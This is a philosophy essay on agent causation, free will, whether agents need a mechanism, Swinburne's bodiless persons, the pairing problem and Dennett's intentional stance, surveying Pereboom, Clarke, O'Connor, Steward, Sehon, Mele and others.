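Derk Pereboom directs the missing-agent objection at event-causal libertarians in particular. Suppose a woman finds a wallet, and her moral reasons to return it are exactly as strong as her selfish reasons to keep it. Her desires and beliefs make it about 50% probable that she will decide to return it. Pereboom argues that if only such events bear on her decision, nothing settles whether she decides to return the wallet. So she doesn't settle it either, and she lacks the control she needs to deserve praise or blame.

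Clarke replies that by deciding to return the wallet, the agent settles whether she does so, even if her deciding consists in certain mental events causing an intention. Her desires don't settle it, because she could have had them and kept the wallet. Pereboom could insist that only a basic cause can "settle" anything, but then event-causal libertarians will deny that free will requires settling in that sense. And he can't say that no agent is present, since he grants that a decision occurs, and every decision is made by someone. Clarke concludes that the objection can succeed only if it shows that all action, free or not, needs an agent as its basic cause.

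In *Agency Incompatibilism and Divine Agency*, Helen Steward (2015) argues that beliefs, desires and intentions are not the sort of thing that could make a body's movement inevitable. A man can lie in bed fully intending to get up, but for his legs to move, he also has to do something.

### What these theories leave without a mechanism

Almost all defenders of agent causation accept that agents have inner workings. Their claims concern one step in an otherwise ordinary process, and they disagree about which step.

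Chisholm holds that the agent directly causes the first brain event in an action. Physiology can explain everything from there to the movement of the hand, but no event explains why the first one occurred. He infers that in one strict sense "there can be no science of man", because nobody could deduce what a man will try to do from his beliefs, his desires and the stimuli acting on him. He allows that desires often do make us act, but says they can also "incline without necessitating", in Leibniz's phrase. His example is an official who would never ask for a bribe but who, on learning that somebody is leaving $10,000 in cash behind his garage, could not bring himself to stop it. The official is free not to ask for the money, but his desire for it makes him unable to refuse it.

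Timothy O'Connor describes people as "not wholly moved movers" in *Agent causation* (1995). He distinguishes two sorts of property. *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism* illustrates the first with a stone whose mass of 100 kg gives it the power to crush an egg. If someone drops the stone on the egg, the egg must break. Properties of the second sort only "make possible the direct, purposive bringing about of an effect" by whoever has them. In *Persons and Causes* (2000) O'Connor suggests that the power to choose is *emergent*, meaning that it appears when matter is organised in a certain way, as in a human brain, and lasts only as long as that organisation does, but is not just the combined powers of the parts. In *Motivations for an Agent Causal Account* (2012) he argues that agent causation does not require a soul separate from the body, though it may require emergent powers of this kind.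 So the brain explains why a person has the power, and her reasons make some choices more probable than others, but her exercise of the power, by which she brings about an intention, has no mechanism.

Clarke once developed a theory that leaves even less unexplained, although he never fully endorsed it. *An Agent-Causal View of Free Will*, an early statement of his approach, allows earlier events to be probabilistic causes of free actions. On this view, the woman and her reasons jointly cause her decision to return the wallet. Her reasons contribute through a mechanism, so only her own contribution lacks one.

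For Steward, agents are animals, including sheep and birds. A gazelle that has just spotted a crouching lion may be unable to stop itself from running, so its nervous system can explain why it flees. But if its running is an action, Steward holds, nothing earlier can have fixed exactly when it sets off and what path it takes. The gazelle settles these details as it runs, using a "two way power", a power it could have refrained from using. This particular run, with all its details, was therefore not inevitable, and no mechanism explains why it had to occur.

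Believers in a separate self are closer to the idea of an agent without a mechanism. E. J. Lowe held that a person is distinct from her body and is a simple substance with no parts of her own, though she shares the body's shape and weight. But he thought human beings depend on their brains to think and act. Richard Swinburne, who believes that people are essentially souls, compared the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket in *The Evolution of the Soul* (1986). The bulb doesn't shine when it is out of the socket, although Swinburne thought God could make it do so. Both philosophers therefore accept that, in practice, human agents need a mechanism.

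Steward's view that no action can be inevitable even counts against one candidate for an agent without a mechanism, a God who always has to do what is best. Such a God may have no alternative to some actions. Steward answers that reasons usually settle only what type of thing to do, so God might have to part the Red Sea but could part it a centimetre further west. If God's goodness fixes every detail as well, Steward would rather deny that such a God is an agent than accept that an action can be inevitable.

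### Why now?

In his 1934 lecture "Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism", C. D. Broad asked how an agent, as the cause of an event, could explain when the event happens. When a spark sets off an explosion, the time of the spark explains the time of the explosion. But suppose a woman who has been sitting in her chair since seven o'clock switches on her lamp at 7.40. If she herself was the whole cause, and no change in her contributed, nothing in the cause seems to explain why the lamp came on at 7.40 rather than at 7.39, when she was also there.

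O'Connor and Clarke can answer that agents change and acquire their reasons at particular times. By 7.38 it had become too dark for the woman to read. On Clarke's theory, her noticing the dark is one of the causes of what she did, and on O'Connor's it made her more likely to do it. Both theories can therefore explain why she switched on the lamp that evening and not at noon, but not why she did so at 7.40 and not 7.41. Their defenders have to say that she settled the exact time in acting, which gives up on the kind of explanation Broad wanted. But physicists can't explain why a particular radium atom decays at 7.40 either, and they don't conclude that the atom's instability is irrelevant to its decay.

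This answer assumes an agent that notices things and comes to want things. Someone who believes in an agent that never changes needs a different answer, for example that God decided from eternity that certain things should happen at certain times.

### Luck and the replayed choice

In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), Peter van Inwagen asks us to imagine Alice, who has to choose between lying and telling the truth. She tells the truth, and nothing in the past determined that she would. God then repeatedly returns the universe to exactly its state just before her choice and lets it run on. After hundreds of replays, she has told the truth about half the time and lied the rest. Anyone watching would conclude that the next result is a matter of chance. Van Inwagen, who believes in free will, thinks that agent causation doesn't help, because the replays would look the same even if Alice herself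 caused the outcome every time.

Clarke makes a similar point about an agent who decides to do what she has just judged best. In another possible world with the same laws and past, she decides against it. Even if she is the basic cause of her decision in both worlds, the difference between them still looks like luck. Clarke therefore separates the problem of luck from the problem of the disappearing agent, since treating the agent as a basic cause may solve the problem of the disappearing agent without solving the problem of luck. Pereboom disagrees and argues that agent causation can solve both.

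A defender might say that an even split in the results doesn't show a lack of control. Someone who calls heads or tails a thousand times and says "heads" about half the time still controls each call. But that person's mood may differ slightly from call to call, whereas everything beforehand is the same in each of Alice's replays.

The defender's better reply is to admit that nothing explains why Alice told the truth rather than lied, but deny that control requires such an explanation. On this view, controlling a choice is just causing it for a reason, and Alice had a reason to tell the truth and a reason to lie. The view is consistent, but people who find the replay argument compelling will think it leaves out what they meant by control. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

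### Choices and the statistics of physics

In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Pereboom objects that agent causation fits badly with physics. Part of the difficulty, as Carey describes it in *2008 EPS Papers (Carey)* (2008), is that it seems either agents can override the laws that govern the particles in their bodies, or those laws are incomplete. Since the laws of quantum physics give only probabilities, one might hope to avoid this by supposing that agents choose among the outcomes the laws allow.

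Pereboom's reply relies on large numbers of choices. If the physical part of a certain kind of choice has a probability of 0.32 according to the laws, then the laws predict about 3,200 such choices in 10,000 cases. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.32 × 0.68), or about 47, so a total below 3,100 or above 3,300 would be surprising. If the people choosing are not subject to these laws, their total might fall within this range once, but it would be a wild coincidence if the totals always matched the laws' predictions for every kind of choice.

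O'Connor can deny that the totals have to match. If a new power emerges in brains, the laws physicists have worked out for particles elsewhere may not cover everything particles do in a person who is choosing. That would remove the coincidence, but we should then expect departures from the known laws, and nobody has found any. Although no one has tracked the particles in a brain closely enough during a decision to rule out such departures, the success of the known laws everywhere else is a reason to doubt that they fail there.

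Clarke avoids the coincidence differently, by letting laws govern agent causation too. If the events in a woman's brain give her decision a probability of 0.32, that is also the probability that she will join in causing it. He has argued that nobody has given a good reason why a free agent must be exempt from such laws. However, no experiment could distinguish his theory from one without agent causation, because the two predict the same totals. Carey believes that agent-causalists can meet Pereboom's objections. Pereboom accepts that agent causation is possible but rejects it on the evidence. Clarke went further in 2003 and concluded that it is probably impossible, though Franklin reports that he did not do so with "a great deal of confidence".

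### How the power works

Buckareff's objection would apply even if physics left room for agent causation. He assumes that objects have real causal powers, and asks what an agent adds to her own powers. Salt, for example, has the power to dissolve in water, and water has the power to dissolve salt. When the two are mixed, both powers are exercised and the result is brine. These powers are properties, or ways that the salt and the water are.

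O'Connor says that an agent's special power is to cause an intention in order to satisfy a desire or achieve an aim. Buckareff points out that a defender of the causal theory can accept much of this and say that the power derives from simpler ones, which make up the agent's motives and ability to respond to reasons. On this account, the agent's properties do all the causing, and nothing is left for the agent to cause as an object. Buckareff grants that we may be unable to define agent causation in other terms, but he denies that it is anything more than the working of the agent's properties.

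The natural reply is that properties don't do anything. When salt dissolves because it is soluble, the thing that dissolves is the salt, not its solubility. If that is right, an agent who acts because of her properties is still the one who acts. But the same reasoning applies to salt, so it doesn't show that agents are causes in any special sense.

### If all causes are substances

Lowe embraced this consequence, maintaining in *Personal Agency* (2008) that "all causation is fundamentally substance causation". A substance here is a thing that has properties and lasts through changes, such as a brick or a person. Lowe reversed Davidson's account of the brick and the window. He held that the brick broke the window by moving, and that calling its movement the cause is shorthand for this. Swinburne's *Agent Causation* (2012) likewise holds that people and physical substances exercise the same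 kind of causality, though people, unlike bricks, exercise it intentionally. John Hyman suggests that neither substance causation nor event causation is more basic, since events become causes by being part of what things do, and things can use their powers only through events.

P. F. Strawson ridiculed the "obscure and panicky metaphysics of libertarianism", and many philosophers considered basic agent causation a prime example. If Lowe is right, such causation is no stranger than a brick breaking a window.

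Franklin argues that if anyone should believe in agent causation, everyone should. He first attacks the usual argument for it, that it gives people more control than they could have if earlier events determined their actions. Suppose Jones is choosing between Yale and Harvard, and his motives make it 70% likely that he will use his agent-causal power to choose Yale. Franklin asks why motives couldn't also make this 100% likely. Jones could then be the basic cause of an inevitable choice. O'Connor had argued that nothing can cause an agent's causing something. Lighting a fuse causes an explosion by causing the first event in it. But the first item in an agent's causing is the agent, and no event can cause a person in that way. Franklin answers that this rules out only one way of causing an agent's causing something.

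He thinks the real motive for the theory is a view about the self. A thief stands in front of a church poor box. He needs money, but he remembers promising his dying mother to live a good life. To determine what he does, he must decide between these motives himself. From here Franklin reasons as follows:

1. A person determines a decision only if he weighs his motives and, on that basis, causes the decision.
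2. If states and events do this work, then he does it only if he is identical with some of them.
3. Nobody is identical with any state or event, or with a set of them.
4. So if a person determines his decision, he must cause it himself, and states and events alone cannot.

The argument does not depend on whether the past determines the decision, so it has the same force for people who think free will is compatible with determinism. Franklin says that anyone who resists it must either identify a person with a collection of mental states, as Hume did, or hold, as Velleman does, that some of a person's states act on his behalf.

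The second step is doubtful. A man digests his lunch, although enzymes break down the food and he is not identical with his enzymes. Franklin can say that deciding is different, because a man has to do his own deciding, but this is what he set out to prove. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, compares the dispute with an older one about whether brain events leave the mind anything to cause. One answer to the older question is that the mind and brain events don't compete as causes, and he suggests that philosophers have paid too little attention to the parallel answer about agents. On that answer, the thief and the events in him both cause the decision, as the man and his enzymes both digest the lunch.

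Even if Franklin's argument succeeds, it does not show that an agent could lack a mechanism. Jones could have a complete brain whose workings made his choice inevitable and still be the basic cause of that choice. Lowe's claim does not show this either. On his view, when water dissolves sugar, the fundamental cause is the water rather than any event, but the water still dissolves the sugar because its molecules surround the sugar's molecules and pull them apart. Calling something a basic cause in this sense specifies what kind of thing does the causing and leaves open whether that thing has working parts.

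Lowe's claim makes agents less odd but also less special. Clarke remarks that if all causes are substances, a "disappearing solvent" objection should work as well as the disappearing-agent one. If agents are the only substances that are basic causes, defenders of agent causation have to explain why causation works differently in this one case, which Clarke thinks is a heavy burden. Most of them want agents to differ from water, so they add that an agent acts for reasons and could have refrained. The causal theory also accepts that agents act for reasons. The power to refrain when everything beforehand is the same raised the problem of luck, and that power is just as puzzling if bricks are causes too.

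## The view that explanation by purposes needs no mechanism, even for minds without bodies

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for the cause of an action, as Davidson and the defenders of agent causation both do, though they disagree about what that cause is. On these philosophers' view, "she switched on the lamp in order to read" describes the woman's aim and fully explains why she did it, whatever her nerves were doing. Swinburne does treat intentions as causes, but he thinks an explanation can stop with a person's intention even if that person has no body.

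### Purposes and neurons

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe describes a man pumping poisoned water into the tank of a house. If asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he could answer that he is pumping, and if asked why he is pumping, that he is doing it to poison the people who live there. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if this kind of "Why?" applies to it. She contrasted the poisoner's answers with those that give a "mental cause", as when someone pacing about says that a military band has excited him. One could list all of the poisoner's reasons without mentioning his nervous system.

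Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, asked whether such answers could be true alongside a complete physiological account. By "mechanism" he meant the doctrine that neurophysiology can explain and predict every movement of the human body that no outside force causes. That is a claim about how much neurophysiology explains, so it is clearer to call it complete neural explanation. In his example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and the man climbs a ladder. The explanation by purposes goes as follows:

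1. If a man wants his hat back and believes that he must climb a ladder to get it, he will climb, provided that nothing counts against it.
2. This man had that desire and that belief, and nothing counted against climbing.
3. So he climbed.

Malcolm thinks the first premise is true because of what "want" means. Suppose a ladder is available, the man isn't afraid of heights, and he doesn't expect anyone to take the ladder away while he is up there. If he still stays on the ground, he didn't want his hat. A law connecting a brain state with a movement, by contrast, could turn out to be false no matter how many obstacles one excludes.

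Malcolm infers that neural laws can't be more basic than the principles of purposive explanation. He compares two laws about hunger. Suppose going without food makes people hungry only by depleting their cells. Then the law that fasting causes hunger depends on the law that depleted cells cause hunger, and it would fail if something else kept the cells supplied. The principles of purposive explanation can't fail in this way, on his view, because they are true by the meaning of "want".

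This is right about the principle, but it doesn't show that wanting is independent of the brain. A poison by definition harms people who take enough of it, yet chemistry explains why arsenic is a poison. Similarly, neurons may explain why a man is the kind of thing that wants hats and climbs ladders to get them.

Some philosophers, such as A. I. Melden, thought that explanations by purposes and causal explanations never compete, because the first concern actions and the second concern bodily movements. Schueler, in *Interpretative Explanations*, sees a puzzle here, since the events that make up an action can also be explained causally under their physical descriptions. Malcolm believed that the two explanations conflict. Suppose a man climbs a ladder to get his hat. Malcolm argued that if the man's neurons completely account for his movements, then the man would have climbed the ladder in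 just the same way without any intention of getting his hat.

Malcolm adds a story about a door. A man turns the knob and the door opens, but a hidden motor opens it at that moment and turning the knob has no effect. So he hasn't opened the door. If a second motor turned the knob, he hasn't turned the knob either. He can still claim to have moved his hand, until a neurophysiologist explains that movement too without mentioning his intention. Malcolm concludes that if complete neural explanation is true, nobody ever does anything intentionally. Since asserting something is an intentional action, nobody could assert the doctrine without refuting it. I can't truly say that I am unconscious, but somebody else can say it of me, whereas Malcolm points out that nobody at all could assert complete neural explanation if it were true.

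If Malcolm is right, an agent cannot have a complete neural mechanism. His argument depends on the claim that the man would have climbed even without intending to. The motion of the molecules in boiling water is enough to cook an egg, but it doesn't follow that the egg would have cooked in cold water, where the molecules move more slowly. If the man's intention is similarly realised in his brain, then without it his brain would have been in a different state, and he would have stayed on the ground.

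Malcolm rejected as meaningless the proposal that the intention is identical with a brain state, partly because nobody could discover where an intention is located. But something can realise an intention even if we can't point to the intention inside it. Malcolm also admitted in a postscript that he had not proved it impossible to explain one series of movements both by neurons and by purposes. Jaegwon Kim reopened the question in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1989). Kim's principle is that an event can't have two explanations that are each complete and independent of the other. The explanations of the egg satisfy this principle because they are not independent, and explanations of the climb by neurons and by purposes could satisfy it too.

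Ludwig Wittgenstein had gone further in remarks published as *Zettel* (1967). A man recognises someone he knew years ago and remembers the name. Wittgenstein asks why this must have a cause in the man's nervous system. He imagines seeds from different kinds of plant that show no difference in structure, although each grows into the kind it came from. A man whose memory worked this way would remember without a mechanism that realises remembering. The story makes sense, as Russell's "mnemic causation" does, but human memory doesn't work like that. After a surgeon removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes in 1953, Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of people he met.

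### Which reason was it?

Davidson held that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes her action, and he challenged defenders of non-causal theories to give another account of what makes it the reason she acts on. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, quotes an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which Al has two reasons to mow his lawn this morning but acts for only one of them. Mowing then suits his schedule, and it would get back at the neighbour who recently woke him by mowing at dawn. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, describes Davidson's challenge as connecting an agent's reasons to what she actually does, not only to what she ought to do.

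In *Teleological Realism* (2005), Scott Sehon holds that to explain an action is to say what goal the agent directed it towards, and that such explanations don't reduce to causal ones. To find the goal, we look for the one that makes the most sense of the behaviour. It should be the most valuable goal that the behaviour is well suited to achieve, given the agent's beliefs and circumstances. The explanation must also fit what else we know about the agent. Löhrer imagines that Sally presses a key and deletes a philosophy paper that she has to submit at once. Pressing that key is an excellent way to delete a file, but Sally cares about the paper and isn't impulsive, so it makes more sense to suppose that she was trying to save it and pressed the wrong key.

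When several goals fit the agent's behaviour, Sehon asks what the agent would have done if things had been different. If Al is mowing for revenge, he would probably have put it off if his neighbour had been away. If he is mowing because the time is convenient, he would have gone ahead.

This is how we would usually find out, but it may not settle what made this the reason Al acted on. A reviewer of Sehon's later book, *Free Will and Action Explanation*, discusses Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. If he would have turned it up even with his wife out, that suggests he is trying to scare the cat. But he may be trying to annoy his wife, and would have done it to scare the cat only if she had been out. Sehon answers that it is a basic fact that Joe directed his behaviour at one goal, and that this fact also makes the claims about what he would have done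 true.

Löhrer considers this a standoff. A causal theorist can't observe which reason caused the action, so she has to rely on the same evidence as Sehon. Each then says that a further fact makes the explanation true, which for the causal theorist is a fact about causation and for Sehon is a fact about direction towards a goal.

The causal theory does, however, make it easier to explain why people so often do what they have reason to do. Capraru raises this question in *Why are people often rational?*, while accepting that Sehon and others have met Davidson's challenge. If reasons don't tend to cause the actions they favour, the pattern looks like an enormous coincidence. George Wilson, another opponent of the causal theory, called it a fundamental fact about agency that people don't even try to do things that serve none of their objectives. According to Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology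 and scientific explanation*, Sehon himself regards the success of everyday explanations of behaviour as a mystery. Sehon can say that agents are bound to be fairly rational, because something whose behaviour never fitted its goals would not be an agent, but that doesn't explain why the world contains so many agents.

### The man whom Martians moved

Mele's best-known counterexample is about Norm, who intends to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from a roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse him, and send electrical jolts to his muscles so that his body climbs just as he intended. If he shows any sign of changing his mind, they stop controlling him. Norm's movements suit his goal, and if he had intended to go somewhere else, the Martians would have moved him there, so on Sehon's theory he seems to be acting. Mele thinks he is not, because the Martians are moving him.

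Sehon accepts that Norm is acting, and says we would hold him fully responsible if he had been about to shoot someone. The reviewer replies that we would do so only if we already believed Norm had pulled the trigger. Sehon also imagines Jane, whose finger is paralysed. Doctors put one device in her brain to detect when she is about to move the finger and another in the finger to move it as she planned. Sehon thinks we would treat these movements like her other actions, but the reviewer doubts it.

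There is a real case much like Jane's. In 2017 Bolu Ajiboye and colleagues described a man, paralysed from the shoulders down, whose brain implant controlled electrical stimulation of his arm muscles. He could drink a cup of coffee, and it would be odd to deny that he was the one drinking it. But his equipment had no plans of its own. The Martians could have refused to move Norm, just as the neurophysiologist in Peacocke's story could have refused, and this may be why many people think that Norm is not in control.

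The reviewer had also proposed a version in which the Martians start moving Norm before he has thought of climbing. Sehon agrees that Norm doesn't act in this case. He says that Norm would be amazed to find himself on a ladder, so climbing can't have been his goal. The reviewer answers that people's own actions sometimes surprise them, as when he found himself beside the stove because he had smelled fresh cookies. The reviewer then supposes that Norm wants to climb but hasn't formed an intention to. Sehon's theory seems to imply that Norm now acts, but it is hard to see how adding a desire could make the difference if the Martians cause all his movements in both versions.

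Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, presses a similar objection against Carl Ginet. For Ginet, someone acts in order to achieve a goal if, while acting, she intends to achieve it by that very action. In Barry's example, a hypnotist, Evan, makes Marti want to impress him and believe that buying hockey tickets will do so. She buys them, intending to impress him. Barry says she doesn't buy them intentionally, because of how she came to have the intention. This example is less convincing than Mele's, because Marti seems to buy the tickets on purpose, though plausibly not freely.

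Norm's case suggests that an agent's purpose has to bring about the movement without depending on somebody else's decision to cooperate, but not that the purpose has to work through parts. If there were no Martians and Norm's intention lifted his feet directly, without nerves, nobody else would be in control. So the case is evidence against explaining actions without causes, but not against Swinburne's view that intentions are causes that need no mechanism.

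### Swinburne's bodiless person

In *The Existence of God* (1979), Swinburne distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A scientific explanation cites an earlier state of affairs and a law of nature. A *personal explanation* cites a person, an intention, and a *basic power*, which is a power to perform a basic action. If a woman moves her finger, the explanation is that she intended to move it and had the basic power to do so. If she lights a lamp, the explanation must also include the fact that pressing the switch closes a circuit.

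Swinburne (1991), in *The Justification of Theism*, defines a person as a being with the power to bring about effects, knowledge of how to do so, and the freedom to choose among them. This definition doesn't include having a body. On his account, God is a person whose power, knowledge, and freedom have no limits except those of logic, so he can do whatever he does as a basic action, without switches or fingers. Even when rain falls according to the laws of nature, God directly keeps each drop disposed to obey them. Swinburne compares this to the way we act directly on our brains, but he denies that the universe is God's body, since God could destroy the universe and still act.

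J. L. Mackie objected to this view in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982). In a passage reprinted in *J.L. Mackie on Mind Creating Matter* (2003), he argues that nothing we know makes it likely that anything can fulfil intentions "without any physical or causal mediation, without materials or instruments". He points out that every agent we have observed has a body, fulfils its intentions through bodily changes, and acquired the ability to do so by evolution, learning or both.

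Swinburne replied in *Mackie, Induction, and God* (1983), and his 1991 paper contains a shortened version. He agrees that a person who moves her hand does it by causing an event in her brain, but he thinks she causes that event directly. He says that if scientists told her which neuron had to fire, she could learn to make it fire. He concludes that we do have experience of intentions taking effect directly.

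People can learn something like this. In 2010 Moran Cerf and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Each patient saw two pictures superimposed on a screen, and a computer made one of them clearer or fainter depending on how certain neurons fired. Patients could make one picture clearer by concentrating on it. But this supports Swinburne only if the patient's intention was something other than brain activity. If the intention was brain activity, some neurons affected others by ordinary physical means. Mackie can accept that, so the example doesn't give him a reason to believe that a mind without a brain could act directly.

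Swinburne's other reply is that a kind of cause can be simple, and worth postulating, even if we have never observed it in its pure form. Physicists could understand a straight-line relation between two quantities even if all the quantities they measured were related in more complicated ways. This shows that Mackie can't reject direct fulfilment just because it is unfamiliar. It leaves open whether an unlimited mind is a simple hypothesis.

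### What the reply leaves unanswered

A direct cause has no mechanism between it and its effect, so it would be a mistake to ask for one. Any chain of causes must include some direct causes, so physicists are in the same position as theists. In *The Metaphysics of Divine Causation*, Adams (2016) defends the coherence of divine causation, although she does not believe in God. She argues that some common assumptions about causation are false and that others are compatible with God's being a cause.

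This answers the demand for a connecting mechanism, but it doesn't explain how a mind without a brain could know things or intend one thing rather than another. A realising mechanism would explain that. Mackie comes close to this question when he asks why God chose this particular universe. He says Swinburne has "only shelved" the details that needed explaining, because there would now have to be details in God to account for the choice.

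Swinburne answers that God's choices follow from what God is. God knows which actions are best and has no desires that conflict with doing them. Where several actions are equally good, he just chooses one. Swinburne calls this choosing a "mechanism", and the only one we know from the inside. It has no parts, and our inside knowledge of it is limited. A woman choosing between two equally good apples doesn't notice any parts at work in her, but the same is true when she remembers a name, which depends on a great deal of brain tissue.

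If Swinburne is right, God doesn't have to work anything out, so he needs none of the steps in the shopkeeper's addition. But he still has to know what rain and suffering are, and to act differently because they differ. A theist may say that this knowledge is basic. That is consistent, but the theist must then treat both the knowledge and the direct power as basic. The experience of moving one's hand doesn't support treating the knowledge as basic, because that experience depends on a brain.

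### Pairing a mind with its effect

A direct cause still has to be the cause of one thing rather than another. Kim used this requirement to argue against immaterial souls in "Lonely Souls" (2001), and his objection is now known as the *pairing problem*. Suppose two guns go off at once and two men die. The first gun killed the first man because it was pointing at him and its bullet travelled to him. Now suppose two souls, neither located in space, both will a certain hand to rise, and it rises. If only the first soul raised it, this can't be because of the soul's distance or direction from the hand. Kim concluded that souls outside space can't cause anything in it.

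Kim argued that saying the hand belonged to the first soul doesn't explain why that soul could move it, since a hand is a soul's own only because that soul can move it. John Foster, a defender of dualism, suggested that there could be laws linking one particular mind with one particular brain. Such laws would settle which soul raised the hand, but they would be unlike any that scientists have found, since those apply to anything of the right kind. Other dualists place the soul in space, as Lowe did with persons. Kim doubted that this helps unless something keeps two souls from being in the same place. One can also deny that causation has to rest on any other relation, in which case it may be a basic fact that the first soul raised the hand and the second did not.

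The problem is less serious for an omnipotent God. If everything he wills happens, then his willing that this hand rise determines which hand rises. But he must still be able to will something about this hand rather than an exact duplicate, without being spatially related to either. Theists can say that God knows each thing individually, but they then need to explain that knowledge without relying on location.

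*Richard Swinburne on Miracles* (2012) describes evidence that could help us tell bodiless agents apart. Suppose prayers to Neptune for shipwrecks often succeeded, as did prayers to Venus for love, but prayers to Neptune for love and to Venus for shipwrecks never did. That would be a reason to believe in two gods and to say which had done what. We would still not know what connects Neptune with a particular wreck, which is what Kim wanted to know.

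The pairing problem arises because a mind has no location, whether or not it has a mechanism. A ghost without working parts would avoid the problem if it stood in the hall and pushed the switch in front of it, but a soul outside space would face it even if it had immaterial parts.

### Whether such explanations predict anything

We can often predict what people will do if we know what they want, and much of our success comes from knowing their limits. A person can't mow their lawn from another city, and won't take revenge on a neighbour they have forgotten. We can't use such limits to predict what an unlimited mind will do. Mackie complained that theism is too vague to make new predictions. The lecture *Mackie's Original Objections* replies that theism doesn't have to be a scientific theory, and that it explains specific facts such as religious experiences and the survival of the Jews. But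 these facts were already known, so explaining them doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them.

Swinburne needs some prediction of what God would do, because he argues that an orderly universe is much more likely if God exists. Suppose the probability of order is 0.5 if there is a God and 0.001 if there is not. Observing order then multiplies the odds that God exists by 0.5/0.001, or 500. If nobody can say how likely God would be to want an orderly universe, we have no basis for the 0.5 and can't calculate the ratio.

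Herman Philipse presents theists with a dilemma in *God in the Age of Science?* (2012). If theism predicts nothing, evidence can't support it, and if it does make predictions, observation may refute them. He doubts that Swinburne's theism has any real predictive power. Swinburne does derive some consequences from God's goodness, for example that nobody will undergo undeserved suffering of infinite intensity or duration, but this is hard to check because no one could observe suffering of infinite duration. Philipse also argues that the word "person" loses much of its meaning when we apply it to a being without a body.

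Gregory Dawes is more accommodating in *Theism and Explanation* (2009). He thinks God's purposes could provide a real explanation without a mechanism or a law. A perfectly rational and powerful God would choose the best way to achieve his aims. Someone who says that God used natural selection to produce human beings must therefore hold that there was no better way, and critics can argue that there was. Dawes still concludes that such explanations are poor in practice, because they are hard to test, give little detail, and come from a tradition without a record of successful explanations.

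A bodiless agent with known habits would be easier to test. Swinburne imagines that people across the corridor pray for an explosion in his room. The room explodes, contrary to the laws of nature, and a voice that comes from no person or machine announces that he deserved a lesson. It would be reasonable to believe that some agent had done this, even without knowing how. Swinburne admits that actual reports of miracles rarely include such voices. In 2006 Herbert Benson and colleagues published a trial of prayer with 1,802 heart-surgery patients. Among patients who did not know whether anyone was praying for them, 52% of those who received prayers had complications, compared with 51% of those who did not. A believer can say that God has good reasons not to take part in experiments, but each such possible reason makes God's actions harder to predict.

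## The view that agency is a pattern of behaviour, whatever produces it

If being predictable in a certain way is what makes something an agent, it matters even more whether we can predict what a bodiless agent will do. Daniel Dennett holds a view of this kind. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), he introduced the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. In "True Believers" (1981), he claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great variety really does have beliefs and desires. He writes about believers rather than agents, but something that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants does things for purposes.

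### Predicting by beliefs and desires

Dennett compares the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting. From the *physical stance*, we use a thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume that a thing will work as its designer meant it to. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, though not if somebody has pumped it full of liquid helium. The intentional stance has four steps:

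1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe. This is mostly the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put within reach.
3. Work out what it ought to want, starting with basics such as survival, food and comfort.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers those desires if those beliefs are true.

In one of Dennett's examples, we hear Mrs Gardner on the phone with her husband. He is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. We can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. To predict this from physics, we would have to calculate the path of every vehicle the husband might meet on the way.

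The strategy seems to work too easily. A lectern stays exactly where it is, as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put and invented the beliefs and desires to fit, so they add no predictive power. (Researchers have since devised formal tests that compare describing a system as an agent with describing it as a device.)

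But an engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and a clever enough physicist might predict us the same way. In 1971 Dennett said that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. That suggests we would stop being agents if cleverer observers arrived. In 1981 he rejected this reading. He imagined Martians who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

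In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explains that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. Suppose a row of 1,000 dots alternates between ten black and ten white, with ten mistakes. Listing every dot takes 1,000 bits. Giving the position of one mistake takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so stating the rule and listing the mistakes takes about 100 bits. The pattern is there despite the mistakes, whether or not anyone notices it. Beliefs and desires similarly give an imperfect summary of a great many movements. Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

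This view defines agency without reference to a mechanism, so it doesn't rule out an agent that has none. If the empty ghost's behaviour fitted the pattern, the ghost would be an agent. But Dennett expects to find machinery wherever there is such a pattern. A thermostat's control unit could just as well regulate the water in a tank, so little about it makes its states concern heat. If engineers gave it eyes that recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would be fit for fewer other jobs, and its interior would have to be far more complicated. Dennett concludes that although he tests only behaviour, the test severely constrains what can be inside a genuine believer.

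Dennett doesn't claim to know what mechanism produces human behaviour. One popular hypothesis is that the brain stores sentence-like representations in a "language of thought", with a separate state for each belief. He expects some loose version of this to be correct, because a finite brain needs compact principles to cope with endless new situations. But he insists that this would be a second pattern, in the brain, and that we can doubt that it exists without doubting the pattern in behaviour.

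### Is a belief something stored?

Eric Schwitzgebel's *dispositionalism* also leaves open what the underlying mechanism is like. On his view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of people who believe it. A woman who believes that the last bus leaves at eleven will tend to leave a party by a quarter to, say "eleven" if someone asks, and feel surprised if she sees a bus at midnight. The account therefore covers thoughts and feelings, not just behaviour, and it can be extended to desires.

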